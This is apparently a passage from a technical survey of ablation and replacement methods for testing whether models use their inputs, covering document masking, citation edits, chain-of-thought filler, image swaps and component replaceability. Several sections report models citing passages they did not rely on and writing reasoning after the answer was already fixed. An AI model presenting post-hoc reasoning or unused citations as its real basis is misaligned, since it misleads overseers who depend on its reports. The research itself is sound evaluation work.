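Covering part of the input can also mislead when the prompt contains a second copy of the fact. Some systems cover the region of a document that a model cites, ask the question again, and withhold the answer if it hasn't changed, assuming the model didn't use the document. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Yuan and colleagues found that covering the annotated region left 86% of correct answers intact when the pages contained another copy, compared with 16% when they didn't. Such a system would therefore withhold most correct answers when copies are present. Copies also affect ContextCite, the method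 based on many random deletions. It ranked the annotated block 13.0 on average when there was a copy and 2.7 when there was none, because the credit was split among the copies.

### Models that comment on the replacement

Larger models sometimes repeat the false value but flag it as a possible error. In *Cited but Unused*, Qwen2.5-14B did this in 140 of its records (25.7%), while the 7B model did it once. When the edited passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the 14B model repeated 2029 but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error.

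The study counts these answers as coming from the passages because they assert the false value. If it left them out, the 14B model's rate of answers from memory would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%.

Comments also make a changed output weaker evidence that the model relied on what was replaced. If a tester replaces an irrelevant document with random characters, the output may include a remark that a document is corrupted, and any measure of textual similarity will register a change even if the answer stays the same. The tester should therefore score the fact in the answer separately from any remarks about the input. Plausible replacements reduce the problem but don't remove it. When dates were only 2 to 5 years off, 7.9% of the 14B model's records still contained an objection.

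A placebo edit helps to separate the effect of losing a fact from the effect of editing the text. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) compares removing the answer from a passage with a placebo edit to the same passage that keeps the answer. If both edits lower accuracy by the same amount, the missing answer isn't the cause.

Another approach is to train the model on masked text from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which learned to reconstruct text with anywhere from none to all of its tokens masked. Even a heavily masked prompt therefore resembles its training data. But the model also learned to infer masked words from the words around them, so a masked fact can still influence the answer if the rest of the prompt implies it.

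### Moving a citation with four words

An edit can also test whether a model relied on the passage it cites. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a model answer questions from five passages and cite one after each sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from one of the answer's sentences, added them to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked the question again with the original source still in the prompt.

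Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. The same kind of citation switch happened for 14.0% of claims on one set of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two others, and 2.9% on questions about other web text. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

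The study also shows why the tester needs a run without the edit. In another version, the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The edit made the model less likely to cite that passage, lowering the rate from 100% to 79–90%. The rate was 100% without the edit because the researchers had selected passages that the model already cited. Without that comparison, a tester could mistake the 79–90% for a large effect of the added words.

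The main result can be read more charitably, since the edited passage does contain the added words and a model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how many cases fit this reading. The experiment is better evidence that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage than of where the answer came from.

### Filler, inserted errors and resampled reasoning

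Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer, but the answer may already be fixed before they write those steps. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests this by either replacing all the reasoning with "..." or changing it to include a mistake that implies the opposite answer. It uses 50 correct responses for each combination of model and data set.

Replacing the reasoning with filler removes its content, so if the answer stays the same, the model can do without that content. Inserting an error tests whether the model follows what is written, and a changed answer shows that it does. A model can follow reasoning it doesn't need, so the result of one edit alone is easy to misread.

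| Answer after filler | Answer after an error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The reasoning has little influence, or the model corrected the error |
| Same | Changed | The model can answer without the reasoning but follows it when it is there |
| Changed | Changed | The answer depends on the reasoning |
| Changed | Same | The model needs the reasoning but corrected the error |

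Filler should be as long as the text it replaces, because extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes comparing a direct answer with answers that follow the model's own reasoning, correct reasoning, slightly corrupted reasoning, and irrelevant text of the same length. If irrelevant text helps as much as the model's own reasoning, the benefit probably doesn't come from the content of that reasoning.

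Replacing a single step usually shows less. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) replaced individual steps with repetitions of "Let me think...", padded to the original length. Models could still recover the right answer from the other steps, even when the replaced step was important. The researchers therefore also measured how much each edit shifted the model's internal activity in later steps. Deleting a step or replacing it with filler generally shifted this activity more than paraphrasing it did.

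Resampling avoids unnatural text by having the model write a step again from the same starting point and then continue. This is a form of conditional replacement in which the model supplies the replacement distribution. However, the model may write the same thing again. If seven of ten new versions contain the same equation as before, and two of the other three lead to a different answer, the answer changes in 20% of all versions but in 67% of those with new content. The tester should report both figures, along with how often the content changed.

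### Models that repair errors

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the largest of these experiments. They took problems in mathematics, science and logic that nine open-weight reasoning models had all solved, including 600 from mathematics. They cut each model's reasoning off at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven edits and let the model continue eight times. The edits were:

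- a step written by another model, or a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far;
- random characters mixed into the last step, or a Wikipedia paragraph in its place;
- a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

A model passed a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models passed nearly every time. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and early edits did more damage than late ones.

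The standard for passing is low, though. If each continuation has a 90% chance of being right, the model passes 99.5% of the time. If an edit lowers that chance to 80%, the model still passes 94% of the time. The choice of problems also favours the models, since all nine had already solved them. Comparing the share of correct continuations after an edit with the share for unedited reasoning would be a more sensitive test.

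A model may process a false step, discard it and redo the calculation, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the step. Longer output can reveal this repair. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, irrelevant text and errors could lengthen the reasoning by more than 200%. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" also played a part in recovery. Paraphrasing kept the content but removed many of these phrases and lowered accuracy, so an answer can change even when the content of the steps stays the same.

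To limit the model's chance to correct an inserted error, the tester can end the reasoning immediately after it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes this variant because models often reached the right answer despite a corrupted chain of reasoning. If the answer is still right, the model recovered without writing any further steps. Another variant also hides the question, so the model has only the corrupted reasoning to work from.

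Asking the model whether somebody edited its reasoning is a poor substitute for these variants. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models detected edits with very modest accuracy and struggled to identify what had changed. They detected edits to their own reasoning about as well as edits to other models' reasoning.

### Swapping the image

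A vision-language model can often answer a question about a picture from the wording alone. *Mirage Probes* (2026) calls an answer a "mirage" when it seems to describe an image but the model has received none. To find out whether a model uses the image, the tester can replace it with noise, a blank rectangle or an unrelated picture, or leave it out. These options can lead to opposite conclusions.

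*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) compared them on models that choose driving actions from pictures of a road. The table gives the percentage of 144 frames on which each model's decision matched its original one. The first column of figures comes from rerunning the identical image.

| Model | Same image | Blank | Noise | No image | Another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
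| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 33 |
| Cosmos3 SR-33B | 88 | 22 | 9 | 22 | 48 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Kimi K3 | 21 | 23 | 19 | 17 | 21 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B nearly always repeated its decision when given the same image and usually changed it when given any other, so its decisions depended on what the image showed. MiniCPM-V-4.5 responded to whether the image showed a road scene, but hardly to which one. It changed its decision on every blank or noisy image, but made the same decision for 99% of frames when given a different road scene. The blank and noisy images alone would have suggested that it relied completely on the picture.

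When rerun on identical images, Kimi K3 matched its own decision only 21% of the time. Its 23% agreement on blank images therefore gives no evidence about whether it relied on the image. Without the repeat runs, a tester might have concluded that it relied on the image heavily.

Blanking an image can also give a different result from removing it. The same study found that SmolVLM, a small model, kept its decision on 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but on only 10% when there was no image. The presence of an image affected its output far more than the content did. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses a black image for its "no-image" condition because some models don't accept a prompt without a picture. For a model like SmolVLM, this would give a very different result from leaving the image out.

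Blank images can also affect a model in ways unrelated to missing content. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how adding an image shifts the point at which models refuse a request. Across 22 combinations of model and settings, the average size of the shift was 0.42 for a blank image and 0.43 for an everyday photograph. A tester who compared the photograph only with no image might attribute to its content a shift that almost any image would cause. Comparing it only with a blank image would hide the shift. The tester therefore needs to run the model with the photograph, with a blank image, and with no image.

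When replacing an image with noise, it helps to match the original's basic properties. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) uses Gaussian noise of the same size as the image, with the same average and spread in each colour channel. The prompt length and the position of every image token stay the same, so a change in output can't come from a shorter prompt or a much darker picture.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared replacing an image with noise to replacing it with plain black or plain white. It ran Qwen3-VL-4B on each replacement while copying in the internal activity at the text positions from a run on the real image. On questions about where objects were, the model answered correctly 95.8% of the time with noise, 96.7% with black and 96.1% with white. On object recognition, the figures were 81.9%, 91.7% and 91.7%. The paper describes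 the results as robust to the type of corruption. That is fair for the general pattern, but recognition accuracy was about ten points lower with noise, which is large enough to matter when comparing tasks.

### A lexical replacement control

When a model reacts to a change, it may be reacting to something simpler than the intended change, such as an out-of-place word. To check for this, a *lexical replacement control* swaps visible words without making the intended change.

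*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect changes to their own internal activity. The prompt lists ten words. In some runs, the researchers leave the text unchanged but add a pattern of activity representing a concept, such as "ocean", at the position of one word. The model has to name that position or answer "none". Three models named the right position 44–66% of the time, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions.

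Zou and colleagues tested whether the added activity has the same effect as an unexpected word in the list. They added no activity and instead replaced one of the ten words with the concept's name or, in a second version, with a random word. Each version had about 30,000 trials per model. The models located the replaced word only 0.87–11.13% of the time, and the concept's name had no consistent advantage over a random word. An unexpected word therefore can't explain the much higher accuracy in the main experiment.

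LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest scores, but they overstate how well it detected the replaced word. With one set of labels, it named a position in 87% of runs where the researchers had changed nothing, so guessing alone would have found the replaced word almost 9% of the time. The control is also narrow because the researchers asked the models about changes to internal activity. The low scores therefore don't show that the models would miss an odd word if asked to look for one.

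Replacing a word removes the old word and adds a new one, and either change may affect the output. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, separated the two effects inside a small model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", but early in training it preferred "John". They replaced the internal activity at the second "John" with activity from a sentence that had "Alice" there, which moved the logit difference towards "Mary" by 0.953. Random activity of the same overall size moved it by 0.920, so nearly all of the effect came from losing "John" rather than gaining "Alice".

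### Replacing a network's components with a description

The same logic can test a description of how a network works. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, start with a readable program that is supposed to perform the same steps as the network. If the description is right, replacing one of the network's components with the matching step of the program should leave the output unchanged. For a network with components $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, their axiom of *component replaceability* requires, for the second component,

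$$P\left(f(x) = f_3(\gamma(h_2(\alpha(f_1(x)))))\right) \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $h_2$ is the program's second step, $\alpha$ translates the network's activity into the program's symbols, $\gamma$ translates the result back, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. *Prefix replaceability* replaces every component up to a given point, which can reveal errors that build up from one step to the next. Palumbo and colleagues tested both on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Replacing the first block with a program that splits the formula into clauses changed the output on at most 4.18% of formulas, at 95% confidence. For the next component, which checks possible truth values, the limit was 1.28% with a detailed description and 0.29% with a simpler one. These low rates depended on $\gamma$ giving active neurons an exaggerated value; without that, they rose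 to 24.9% and 13.5%. The simpler description also did worse at predicting the network's internal state, with an error rate of 30.9% against 18.2%, even though replacing the component with it changed fewer outputs. A replacement can therefore preserve the output without accurately describing what it replaced, which is why Palumbo and colleagues have separate axioms that compare the internal states directly.
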